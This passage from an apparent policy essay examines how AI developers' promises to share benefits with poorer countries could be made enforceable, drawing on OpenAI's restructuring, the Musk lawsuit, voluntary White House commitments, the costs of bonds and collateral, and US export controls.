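OpenAI said in May 2025 that it would move to ordinary shares (OpenAI 2025). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, argued that the cap had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not now that there were many strong developers. He also said that OpenAI needed hundreds of billions of dollars to serve its users, and might eventually need trillions. His argument has some merit, because an investor who can buy uncapped shares in a rival has little reason to accept a cap. But it also means that competition, which was always likely, was enough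 to end the promise to cap returns.

OpenAI completed the change that October. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, got 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. It also got a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest. The company became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit that must pursue a stated mission as well as shareholder returns.

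Whether this was a good trade for the nonprofit depends on how much OpenAI ends up being worth. Suppose all the capped investors and employees together could have earned at most $1 trillion (an invented figure, since OpenAI never published the total).

| Value of OpenAI | Nonprofit's share under the caps | Nonprofit's 26% stake |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $0 | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $0 | $260 billion |
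| $2 trillion | $1 trillion | $520 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

On these numbers, the nonprofit gains from the change only if OpenAI is worth less than about $1.35 trillion, and loses above that. In September 2026 investors were discussing a valuation of about $1.2 trillion, according to CNA's *OpenAI forecasts cash burn near $280 billion by 2030, FT reports*. The warrant makes little difference in the table because it depends on a tenfold rise from $500 billion, to about $5 trillion.

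The caps may have been worth much less than the table implies. If they had risen by 20% a year, the $1 trillion would have grown to $6.2 trillion after ten years, and even a $5 trillion company would have owed the nonprofit nothing.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thinks OpenAI's nonprofit got a bad deal in the restructuring. In *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, he objects that the nonprofit had held most of the profit interests in a company worth well over $500 billion. He argued that a fair exchange would have left it with more than half the shares, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. In response, OpenAI points to the warrant and to the timing of the nonprofit's access to funds. Its chair, Taylor (2025), wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* that the nonprofit now has a direct path to major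 resources before AGI arrives.

Critics tend to give Taylor's point too little weight. Shares the foundation already holds are safer than a claim on profits that might never come, as with the Windfall Clause. But to get them, the foundation gave up much of its claim on a very large windfall, which is when poorer countries would most want a share.

OpenAI's investors had better protection than the nonprofit did. In the last two fundraising rounds before May 2025, they reportedly got the right to take back tens of billions of dollars if OpenAI did not end the nonprofit's control by certain dates. Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control* put the sum at $26.6 billion plus interest. OpenAI thus stood to lose far more money by keeping its structure than by dropping the profit cap.

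### Who could object

OpenAI's nonprofit existed to benefit all of humanity, but that purpose does not give members of the public the right to sue. Under Delaware law, the state's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). California's attorney general supervises charitable assets held in that state. In April 2025, a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general to act, and OpenAI accused them of "serious misconceptions" in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025). The petitioners could not compel the attorney general to act, and a government in Africa or South Asia could not have done so either.

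OpenAI's original plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Because the two attorneys general intervened, the nonprofit kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors, and its safety committee kept the power to halt the release of a model. The intervention did not stop OpenAI from removing its cap on investors' profits.

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires the company to give the foundation, free of charge, the models, tools and staff time it reasonably needs for its mission. This comes close to benefit-sharing in kind. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the foundation's board decides, and the arrangement cannot end without the foundation's consent. The foundation might be able to use this clause to provide free AI services to clinics in poor countries.

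The weakness is that the foundation's directors would make that decision, and when the restructuring closed, seven of the eight also sat on the company's board. The agreement required only one more of them to leave the company's board within a year. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. The nonprofit's board did dismiss Altman in November 2023, but he was back within days, which if anything supports Weissman.

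Under the California agreement, the foundation must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before consenting to a change in OpenAI's control or mission. A San Francisco court would settle any dispute. The agreement sets no penalty, deposit or minimum level of grants, so a judge could order OpenAI to comply but would have no agreed sum to award.

The OpenAI Foundation has started to give money away. It awarded about $41 million in 2025 and ended the year with assets of about $167 billion, which made it the largest charity in the United States, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), quoting the New York Times. The awards were a tiny fraction of its assets, but the restructuring closed only in late October. In the eight months to December 2026, the foundation approved $1 billion in grants and paid out several hundred million, the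 Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026). It has said it will commit $25 billion, focusing initially on health and on making society more resilient to AI (Neowin). Poorer countries may well benefit from the health work, but the foundation can spend the money wherever it likes.

### Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk, a co-founder who gave money to OpenAI until 2017, tried to enforce its original mission as a donor. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers let the claim go to trial, although she called the evidence unclear. Musk said his gifts had a specific charitable purpose and came with conditions, including that OpenAI remain a nonprofit (Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*). OpenAI's lawyers replied that the gifts had no conditions. If Musk had won, OpenAI and Microsoft might have had to pay the foundation up to $150 billion (Michigan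 Public, 2026).

The outcome depended on whether Musk had sued in time, because a claim of this kind must be filed within three years. Musk argued that the breach was complete only in 2023, when a $10 billion investment by Microsoft led OpenAI to remove its profit caps, according to the Daily Journal. OpenAI answered that the three years had started much earlier, since it had set up the for-profit in 2019. On 18 May 2026 the jury took two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late, and the judge agreed. The jurors did not rule on whether OpenAI had broken its promise (Fortune, 2026).

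The verdict resolved only part of the lawsuit. Antitrust claims and OpenAI's counterclaims remained, and in July the judge appointed a mediator for them (MLex (2026)). According to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, by 10 August the judge had not issued the separate final judgment Musk wanted so that he could appeal immediately. Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026) described the case as closed in November, but it is mainly about a separate Texas lawsuit over ChatGPT's place on the iPhone, which goes to trial in March 2027.

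No court has therefore decided whether anyone except a public official could have enforced the cap. The time limit could also defeat claims by recipients of other promises. OpenAI changed its structure in stages over six years, and at each stage a claimant could reasonably have waited to see what the change meant. A benefit-sharing contract can avoid this problem by listing the events that count as a breach, such as any rise in a cap, and requiring the developer to report them.

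### The White House commitments of 2023

One company's broken or renegotiated promise is weak evidence about the rest of the industry. For a wider sample, in 2023 the Biden administration persuaded 15 companies to sign eight voluntary commitments on AI, and Apple joined in July 2024. The commitments ranged from testing models for dangerous abilities to supporting research on problems such as climate change and cancer.

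In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked all 16 companies that made the commitments. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, each taken word for word from the text. They then searched what each company had published up to the end of 2024 and gave it a point for each question where they found enough evidence that it had done what it promised.

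The average score was 53%, with OpenAI top at 83% and Apple last at 13%. The six highest scorers, all with at least 60%, were the members of an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. Scores also varied a lot between the eight commitments. At least one company got full marks on six of them, but the average for protecting model weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to copy a model, was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

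These scores measure only what companies disclosed. A company with excellent security that published nothing about it would score zero, though it might have good reasons to keep quiet, and only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report anything publicly. A company could also earn points for a policy that it published and then neglected. Some of the companies barely develop models of their own, so a promise to guard model weights hardly applied to them. Apple had only about five months between signing and the cut-off. Wang and colleagues also cannot tell which companies would have done the same things without signing.

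Vague commitments are hard to check. The one closest to benefit-sharing asked companies to "support" work on society's greatest challenges, which a single modest grant could arguably satisfy. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show they had been met, and suggest a public report after six months. A promise of AI services for poorer countries would need at least a quantity, a date and a named recipient to be scored.

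### The pledges of 2026

AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI.) The accord sets deadlines, which the 2023 commitments lacked. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

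The accord covers safety and includes no benefit-sharing. It is voluntary, and a company that misses a deadline forfeits nothing. But the same administration had stopped Anthropic from exporting its newest models in June, so the companies have reason to stay on good terms with it. Poorer countries have no similar leverage over American developers, so meeting the accord's deadlines would be weak evidence that the companies would keep promises to those countries.

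Anthropic's seven co-founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their shares in the company. The company's October filing for a public share sale describes both the pledge and an arrangement that leaves the founders with a majority of votes on most questions however many shares they give away, as Fortune reported that month. This arrangement makes the pledge easier to keep, because the founders can give away their shares without losing control. The pledge binds only the founders, not Anthropic, and unless they have signed a binding promise to a particular charity, nobody can sue them for the shares. If the filing misdescribed the pledge, investors might have a claim, but the intended beneficiaries would not.

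Promises about access in poorer countries have been even weaker. At the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, leading developers signed voluntary commitments to share anonymised data on how people use AI and to test their models in more languages. Better performance in Swahili or Bengali would benefit people who speak those languages, but a company might pursue it anyway to win customers, and no country can use these commitments to demand a given amount of computing power.

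Google made a comparable promise before its own share sale in 2004. Its founders wrote that they intended to contribute "approximately 1% of Google's equity and profits in some form" to a foundation. Google gave $90 million to a new foundation in 2005, set up a philanthropic arm, Google.org, and has made grants ever since. The loose wording made the promise hard to break, but Google broadly did what it had said.

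| Promise | Who could enforce it | Record by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Google's 1%, 2004 | Nobody | Broadly kept |
| OpenAI's profit cap, 2019 | State attorneys general, and possibly a donor | Replaced by shares in 2025 |
| White House commitments, 2023 | Nobody | Average disclosure score of 53% |
| OpenAI's agreement with California, 2025 | California's attorney general | In force |
| New Delhi commitments, 2026 | Nobody | Too early to judge |
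| White House Accord, 2026 | Nobody in court | First deadline on 31 December |
| Anthropic founders' pledge, 2026 | Nobody, unless a charity holds a signed promise | Too early to judge |

The companies and their founders would forfeit no asset by breaking any of these promises, so little except reputation is at stake. Google's pledge cost about 1% of its profits, which a company could easily afford to avoid looking ungenerous. OpenAI's profit cap might have cost its investors trillions, and OpenAI needed more money from those investors.

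A debt of $10 billion in AI services would fall between these two. OpenAI expected revenue of $36 billion in 2026, according to CNA, and a cash burn of $278 billion between 2026 and 2030, mostly because of computing costs. If the services fell due in one of those years, the recipients would be asking for chips that OpenAI's investors and lenders had paid for.

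## What an AI developer could post, and what its home government could block

Some of the companies behind those promises could now afford to post collateral. At the end of September 2026, Anthropic held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). A $5 billion bond, half the value of the AI services in the running example, would use less than 4% of that.

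Recent proposals for AI benefit-sharing cover what to share in more detail than how to secure the promise. Researchers at GovAI predicted in 2025 that recipients would doubt promises from leading AI states and companies, partly because only five of 31 OECD countries had exceeded the UN's foreign aid target of 0.7% of national income in 2023. They want "credible assurance mechanisms" to accompany any commitment, but leave the choice to future international talks. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes setting up AI development funds through the UN, the World Bank and regional development banks. Such a fund could hold the claim to the collateral on behalf of all the poorer countries in the example.

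### Six kinds of collateral

Suppose each asset is worth $5 billion when the developer posts it.

| Asset | Who holds it | If the developer fails | If it succeeds beyond expectation | Use to the recipients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash in escrow | A neutral bank | $5 billion | $5 billion, perhaps too little | Buys anything |
| Standby letter of credit | The recipients hold a bank's promise | $5 billion if the bank is sound | $5 billion, perhaps too little | Buys anything |
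| Surety bond | The recipients hold an insurer's promise | Up to $5 billion, after the insurer accepts the claim | No more than $5 billion | Buys anything, but later |
| Shares or warrants | A neutral holder | Little or nothing | Much more than $5 billion | Must be sold first |
| Reserved computing capacity | Whoever owns the data centre | Perhaps nothing | Rises with the price of computing | Needs engineers and good connections |
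| Model weights | A neutral, very secure laboratory | The last model deposited still works | Current only if the developer keeps depositing | Needs chips and engineers |

Cash is the simplest collateral. In the United States, money in a properly drafted escrow generally stays out of the developer's bankruptcy. But a court may take back a deposit made in the 90 days before bankruptcy to secure an old debt, so the developer should post the money when it signs the agreement.

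A *standby letter of credit* is a bank's promise to pay the recipients when they present a document stating that the developer has defaulted. The bank does not check whether the statement is true, so the recipients get their money quickly, and if they lied, the developer has to sue them. The developer's bankruptcy does not normally stop the payment, because the bank pays with its own money. These letters often run for a year at a time, so the contract should let the recipients claim the full sum if the bank declines to renew.

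An insurer's surety bond also survives the developer's bankruptcy, but the insurer usually investigates the claim and can raise any defence the developer has. A developer that feared a dishonest claim would prefer this, but the recipients would not, because a dispute over whether a model was out of date could last for years.

A developer could post its own shares as collateral without spending cash. It could issue new shares to a neutral holder and cancel them once it had delivered the promised benefits. Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each when it went public in November 2026, so $5 billion would have been about 60 million shares, or less than half a percent of the company. The shares would not need to give foreign governments any votes. Anthropic already has a class of shares that lose their vote until the owner sells them, as Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Amazon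 and Google hold some, and so will Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund, which is to get 5% of the company's shares according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026).

As with the security proposed for the Windfall Clause, the shares may be worth little if the developer fails. A 90% fall in the price would reduce the $5 billion to $500 million. The value of a warrant, which is a right to buy shares at a fixed price, varies even more. A warrant with a fixed price of $83 is worth $83 if the shares double from $83 to $166, and nothing if they end up below $83.

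Reserved capacity would be the most useful asset to post, but a developer may not own the chips it runs on. The Business Times' *Anthropic mum on investment grade as it warns of more debt* (2026) describes a $63 billion deal in which a new company will buy Broadcom chips and lease them to Anthropic. The lenders behind that company have first claim on its assets. If a developer with leases like these went bankrupt, it could probably abandon its promise to reserve capacity, and the recipients' claims would rank behind the lenders'. To avoid this, the developer could prepay a data-centre owner who signs directly with the recipients.

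Model weights are worth far more to the developer than $5 billion, but they would make awkward collateral. A neutral holder would hesitate to hand a dangerous model to a hundred governments because a delivery was late, and the developer would know that. GovAI notes that nobody can recall a model once it has spread widely. A threat to release a model one or two generations old would be more believable. The older model would be less valuable, but the recipients could run it if the developer disappeared, as long as somebody would rent them the chips.

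The recipients could ask for both a letter of credit, in case the developer fails, and shares, in case it succeeds. In the earlier example of a promised fifth of capacity, the bond had to grow to $33 billion. If the developer had posted a $5 billion letter of credit and $5 billion of shares, the shares would cover the remaining $28 billion only if their price had risen more than fivefold. That is possible, but a top-up clause would be safer.

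### The yearly cost of $5 billion

Anthropic's accounts allow a rough estimate of what a bond would cost a leading developer. In September 2026 a group of banks agreed to lend Anthropic up to $15 billion over five years. The interest would be 0.75 percentage points above a benchmark rate if Anthropic had an A credit rating and 1.25 points above it at BBB-, the lowest investment-grade rating. Banks usually charge about the same margin for a letter of credit as for a loan, because they bear the same risk. At 1.25%, a $5 billion letter of credit would cost $62.5 million a year.

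That is probably too low, because Anthropic's only rating in October was a notch below investment grade. *Anthropic信用评级曝光* (许, on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn) reports that investors in Anthropic's chip financing wanted about 8.5% on the part that depended on the company's own credit and 5.75% on the part that Broadcom guaranteed. The 2.75-point gap is a crude price for the risk that Anthropic fails to pay. In a later deal, the riskier part yielded more than 10%, according to CoinGape's *Blackstone Warns Anthropic Could Receive High Junk Credit Rating Following IPO*.

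Posting cash costs more. If the escrow account pays 4% and the developer could have used the money to avoid borrowing at 8.5%, the developer loses 4.5% of the amount posted each year.

| Form of the $5 billion bond | Yearly rate | Yearly cost | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter of credit, lowest investment grade | 1.25% | $62.5 million | 0.09% |
| Letter of credit, priced from the chip financing | 2.75% | $137.5 million | 0.20% |
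| Cash at 4% interest, when borrowing costs 8.5% | 4.5% | $225 million | 0.33% |
| Cash at 4% interest, when borrowing costs 10% | 6% | $300 million | 0.44% |

The last column compares the cost with four times Anthropic's revenue of $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The company had an operating loss of $567 million that quarter, and the bond's quarterly cost would equal 3% to 13% of that loss. Its net loss was $23.29 billion, but Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports that CNBC traced most of this year's net losses to accounting changes in the value of notes and other liabilities.

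The bond is cheap for Anthropic now. It would cost between about $0.3 billion and $1.5 billion over five years to back a promise worth $10 billion. If a developer of that size refused to post it, recipients would have good reason to wonder whether it meant to deliver.

A year earlier the answer would have been different. Anthropic's revenue for the whole of 2025 was $4.59 billion, less than the bond, and its operating loss was $8.06 billion (Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*). Its position could change just as quickly again. It has committed to spend about $895 billion, which the Hindustan Times points out is nearly seven times its cash, and about $70 billion of that is due within a year. If revenue stopped growing, a $10 billion promise to poorer countries would compete with very large bills for chips. The bank might also demand cash before renewing its letter of credit, so the developer would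 face the higher cost just when it was short of money.

### What the home state can stop

The American government can block delivery in several ways, and it added another on 19 November 2026, when a Commerce Department rule on data centres outside the United States that rent out computing power took effect. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to such a data centre if the supplier knows that the centre will provide more than a set amount of computing to companies based in Macau or in countries under an American arms embargo. The main target is China, but the rule also covers companies based in Afghanistan, Cambodia, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Haiti, the sort of countries that might be promised a share of AI's benefits.

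The threshold equals the maximum power of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, a common AI processor, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Renting 750 of them at an illustrative $2 per chip per hour would cost about $13 million a year, so Congolese companies could pass the threshold by spending a tiny part of a $10 billion promise. The rule also covers a data centre whose customer provides AI models to companies in those countries, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Officials will decide licence applications case by case.

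The rule also applies to chips that have already left the United States, so developers and recipients could not rely on keeping the reserved capacity abroad to escape such controls. A foreign data centre needs a new authorisation if it changes how it uses the chips and starts serving restricted companies above the threshold, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). A foreign operator could ignore this requirement, but it would risk losing its supply of American chips.

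The government's legal authority for the rule is open to question. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department had advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to its export regulations, and had lobbied Congress to extend its powers. A developer might eventually win in court, but the recipients would be without the services in the meantime.

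The November rule repealed the previous administration's unenforced licence requirement for exporting the weights of the most advanced models. A developer could therefore place weights with a holder abroad more easily. But the government could still issue another order like the one Anthropic received in June, and it could do so before the developer had deposited anything.

The government can also attach conditions to foreign deals. American companies can ship advanced chips to their own operations in Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand without a licence if they report every month, while a Brazilian company needs a licence. In the United Arab Emirates, only deals between approved parties are exempt from the licence requirement. An American developer could therefore reserve capacity for Brazilians in its own Brazilian data centre more easily than it could give them the chips.

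GovAI describes how a leading AI state could exploit conditions like these. It could restrict a technology that would otherwise have spread through ordinary trade, then offer to lift the restriction in return for concessions and call this benefit-sharing. Under the contract in the example, an export licence should therefore not count towards the $10 billion.

Sanctions can block payment of the collateral itself. In the 1990s the United States barred banks from paying certain standby letters of credit to the government of Yugoslavia or to anyone in the country. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Certain standby letters of credit and performance bonds*, if an American company had arranged the letter, the bank could not pay even into a frozen account until ten business days after notifying the company. Similar rules on Iran do not require anyone to pay the letter once an American company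 has set up a frozen account in place of the payment, according to the text on CustomsMobile.

These precedents are worrying for recipients because the home state was protecting the companies that had posted the collateral. It had some reason to, since a hostile government can claim on a letter of credit without proving a default. But the same protection would have obstructed justified claims as well as dishonest ones.

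Cash is the easiest asset to protect. The US government probably couldn't, in practice, block a deposit in euros or Swiss francs at a bank with little American business, if the bank could pay without the developer's consent. Dollars are riskier because most international dollar payments pass through American banks. A letter of credit from a foreign bank is nearly as safe as cash if the developer has already given the bank the money. If it hasn't, the US government could forbid the developer to reimburse the bank, and a bank that foresaw this might not issue the letter.

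The US government can block transfers of shares in an American company wherever the certificates are held, because the company keeps the register of owners. It can't physically seize model weights held abroad, but running them takes chips that American rules may cover. So recipients can protect money from the home government fairly well, but they can't protect their use of AI as well.

### Firm, state or both

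The recipients could accept a promise from the developer, its home state, or both. If both promise, the developer posts a bond and the home state agrees not to block delivery. Suppose again that there is a 20% chance that the home state blocks the services by year five. The table treats $1 of cash as equal to $1 of services, which overstates the relative value of cash, and it assumes that a developer with a $5 billion bond delivers whenever it is allowed to.

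| Who promises, and what they post | Recipients get if delivery goes ahead | Recipients get if the state blocks it | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, $5 billion bond | $10 billion | $5 billion | $9 billion |
| State, $7.5 billion deposit | $10 billion | $7.5 billion | $9.5 billion |
| Developer, $5 billion bond; state undertakes not to block, and this halves the risk | $10 billion | $5 billion | $9.5 billion |
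| The same, with a $5 billion deposit from the state | $10 billion | $10 billion | $10 billion |

A state that posted nothing is missing from the table because, on the earlier assumptions, it would simply not deliver.

The third row depends on the undertaking changing what the state does. A general promise to "facilitate" exports would change very little. Four specific terms would be worth more:

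1. The state licenses the services in advance for all five years.
2. It exempts payments from the collateral from any sanctions.
3. It may suspend a particular model for security reasons, but the developer must then supply services of equal value using models that remain legal.
4. If it blocks the services altogether for more than 90 days, it loses its deposit and the limits on the recipients lapse.

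The EU's exemption for vaccines going to COVAX is a precedent for the first term. The third term would have covered the June order, because Anthropic could still offer its older models. That term also gives the developer less reason to welcome a ban, since a partial ban would no longer excuse the developer from providing the full value.

Washington is unlikely to put $5 billion in a foreign account, since Congress would have to approve the money and officials like to keep their discretion. The last row of the table may therefore be unachievable. The lapse of the limits is more realistic, and stronger than it first seems. Even if the recipients could no longer threaten to build a frontier model, they could let Chinese companies build the data centres that the agreement had kept out. GovAI notes that one American motive for sharing AI is to build a coalition against its rivals, so this would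 set back a goal Washington cares about.

An undertaking could still fail. The November rule took effect three days after officials released it, with public comments to follow, and officials could withdraw a licence about as easily. A statute would be harder to reverse, but a later Congress could repeal it. Even a weak undertaking leaves the recipients no worse off than the firm's bond alone would, provided they don't accept a smaller bond in exchange.

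### Small firms, escapes and dependence

A bond requirement favours large companies. A start-up that promised $100 million of services would need a $50 million bond on the same scale, and its bank would probably want all of it in cash. If the start-up pays investors 15% and the escrow account pays 4%, the bond costs $5.5 million a year, which could be a large part of its revenue. An agreement could exempt small promises and require a bond once the company passed a certain size, while it still had the money to post one. Developers could also pay into a common fund that covers defaults by any of them. GovAI suggests a global fund with commitments from both developers and states, partly because it would spare each company from designing its own scheme. With a common fund, careful firms would subsidise careless ones unless the fund charged risky members more.

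Developers might also try to move their best models to a new firm and leave the promise with an empty shell, as a signatory of the Windfall Clause might. In the earlier example, the $5 billion bond was enough only because the developer also faced $3 billion in expected damages. A shell would pay no damages, so the bond would have to be $8 billion. To guard against this, the recipients could treat any sale of the main models, or any move of the company's legal home, as a default unless the buyer takes over the promise and the bond. Advance notice is easier to get from a listed company, which must disclose large transactions.

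A deal between a developer and foreign states alone faces a serious objection, which is that private companies should not conduct foreign policy. The developer in the example would be bargaining with governments over which technologies they may build. At Anthropic, where the founders control most votes, seven people could settle terms that affect hundreds of millions. The objection is much weaker if governments negotiate the limits and the developer only signs a supply contract and posts the bond. The home state's undertaking also weakens it by requiring an accountable government to approve the arrangement in public.

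The hardest objection is dependence. GovAI warns that countries could come to rely on a foreign AI system for growth and public services, and then face threats to cut them off. *Open Science, Closed Models* (2026), a study of how funding shapes AI in science, similarly concludes that subsidised access through a company's online service widens participation but deepens dependence. It favours openly available models and regional computing capacity instead. A bond does little about this. If a health ministry has built its clinics' records around one developer's models and loses access, $5 billion in cash will not keep the clinics running the following week.

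Splitting the promise between two American suppliers would help less than it seems to, because Washington could restrain both, as it did with Anthropic and OpenAI in June 2026. A Chinese or European second supplier would protect the recipients better, although the home states might not accept one. The recipients could also take part of the $10 billion as money for engineers and their own data centres, and run open models there. That would be slower and would probably give them weaker AI at first. Some parts of the world would also need electricity and internet connections first, since only 37% of people in Sub-Saharan Africa were online in 2023.

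Refusing all foreign suppliers also has drawbacks. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues warn in *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (2025) that AI's current path risks excluding billions of people from its benefits. A country could reasonably accept some dependence in return for good services now, but it should ask for an older model's weights in escrow as well as the cash. With the weights, it could keep the clinics open while it spent the money on a replacement.
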